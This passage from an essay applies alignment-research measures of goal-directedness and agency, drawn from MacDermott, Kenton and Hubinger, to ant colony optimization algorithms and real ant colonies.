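| A colony that forms a new trail each time | 90% in both | 0.37 |
| A colony whose pheromone never changes after the first arrangement | 90% in one, 10% in the other | 0 |
| A single ant with equal pheromone and heuristic information (β = 1) | 62.5% in both | 0.03 |

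Real colonies that start afresh on each bridge would also score above zero, since most of them select the short branch.

Because b can be negative, a system that always gets the worst outcome scores as high as one that always gets the best. A colony trained with the reversed reward would score 0.37 for path length even though 90 percent of its ants take the long branch. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than random choice.

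*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a measure that is negative in such cases. The score compares a model's performance with what its abilities would allow, so a model that is bad at measuring blocks can still count as fully goal-directed when it builds a tower. Applying this to a colony would first require separating the colony's abilities from its goal. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that earlier work on measuring goal-directedness does not formally consider collective agents, whose parts have different actions, observations and incentives.

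A system scores lower when its goal is easier to achieve. If we treat the whole tour as one choice, a colony that always builds a shortest tour scores 0.41 on the four towns along the road, where two of the three possible tours are shortest. It scores 1.10 on the square of four cities, where only one tour is shortest. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a grid world, where perfect behavior scored lower as the goal area grew, because success was then weaker evidence that the system was pursuing the goal.

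The score also depends heavily on which outcomes one measures. If every ant takes the upper of two equally long branches, the colony scores zero for short paths but gets the maximum score for being on the upper branch. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the evidence of a goal that the chosen variables provide, and a low score does not prove that a system lacks one.

### Adapting to different consequences

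Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would charge a different price if its customers responded differently to prices. The system must be able to learn of the change, for instance through repeated trials. The adaptation must also disappear when the system's actions no longer have an effect.

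Ant System meets these conditions on the bridge because its pheromone adapts to both the swap and the reversed reward. If the branches are equally long, an ant's choice doesn't affect its deposit, so reversing the reward creates no preference for either branch.

A single ant fails this test of agency. Without heuristic information, it does not respond to swapping the short and long branches, or to rewarding long branches more, until the program updates the pheromone. With heuristic information, it responds to the swap but still tends to choose the short branch when long ones are rewarded more. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a thermostat's heater is changed so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent. However, its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together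 with the process that created it is an agent.

They apply the same reasoning to machine learning. A trained system whose policy no longer changes is generally not an agent by their definition, but the training process is. In an ant algorithm, fixed pheromone levels correspond to the trained system, and a run that keeps updating them corresponds to training.

Timing also matters in a real colony. A trail responds to branch lengths and walking speeds while it is forming, but an established Argentine ant trail hardly responds to a new short branch. In AntNet, a node adapts when its own packets take longer, but not when they slow down other nodes' packets. By this test, the node's objective is its own trip times, not the average delay of the network.

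Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method's result depends on which variables a model includes. A detailed model of an actor-critic system contains two agents, while a coarser model contains one. The method also merges decision-makers that share a utility function. In their example, it treats a human and a robot assistant as one agent, which they consider a mistake.

The method could merge a colony into one agent in the same way if the model gives all the ants one shared utility, such as the length of the final tour. Merging them may be less of a mistake here, because the ants are identical and keep no memories from one round to the next. Finding no agent in a single ant but one in the colony is consistent, because only the model of the colony includes the pheromone updates.

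### The designer's goal and the colony's

A sceptic may say that the only goal in an ant colony algorithm belongs to the designer, who wanted short tours and wrote a program to find them. Hubinger and colleagues draw a related distinction between a system's purpose, which is what someone optimized it to do, and its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. Kenton and colleagues also think that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that creates it.

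However, the designer's goal and the program can change separately. If the designer decides to look for long routes but leaves the code alone, the colony continues to favour short ones. If the designer still wants short routes but a typing error reverses the deposit formula, the colony moves to the long branch. The designer's wishes influence the colony only through the code. Nor can those wishes explain why 1/L deposits favour a path with a longer average travel time when the designer wants a shorter travel time. A designer who noticed the error would correct it, so the designer and the program together form a larger system that adapts.

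Real ants show that a system can move toward a target without representing it or having a designer. Evolution shaped their behavior, but a colony forming a trail responds to a new bridge within minutes, which is too fast for evolution. Similarly, Demski notes that actual thermostats store the target temperature, but one can imagine similar systems that correct deviations without storing the target in any one place.

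Hubinger and colleagues would call such a target a behavioral objective, meaning one that a system's behavior appears to optimize. They note that even a bottle cap arguably has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. That objective is trivial because it predicts nothing new. The claim that a new trail will usually form on the faster branch does predict what ants will do on a bridge nobody has built yet, although it fails when one branch opens late.

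Some definitions are stricter than all of these tests. Kenton and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's account of goal-directed systems, which includes self-awareness and planning. Ant System has neither, so it has no goal in that sense. It adapts to its deposits, but that is no reason to expect it to protect its current objective. When the designer reverses the reward, nothing in the program counteracts the change, and the pheromone starts to shift with the next deposit.
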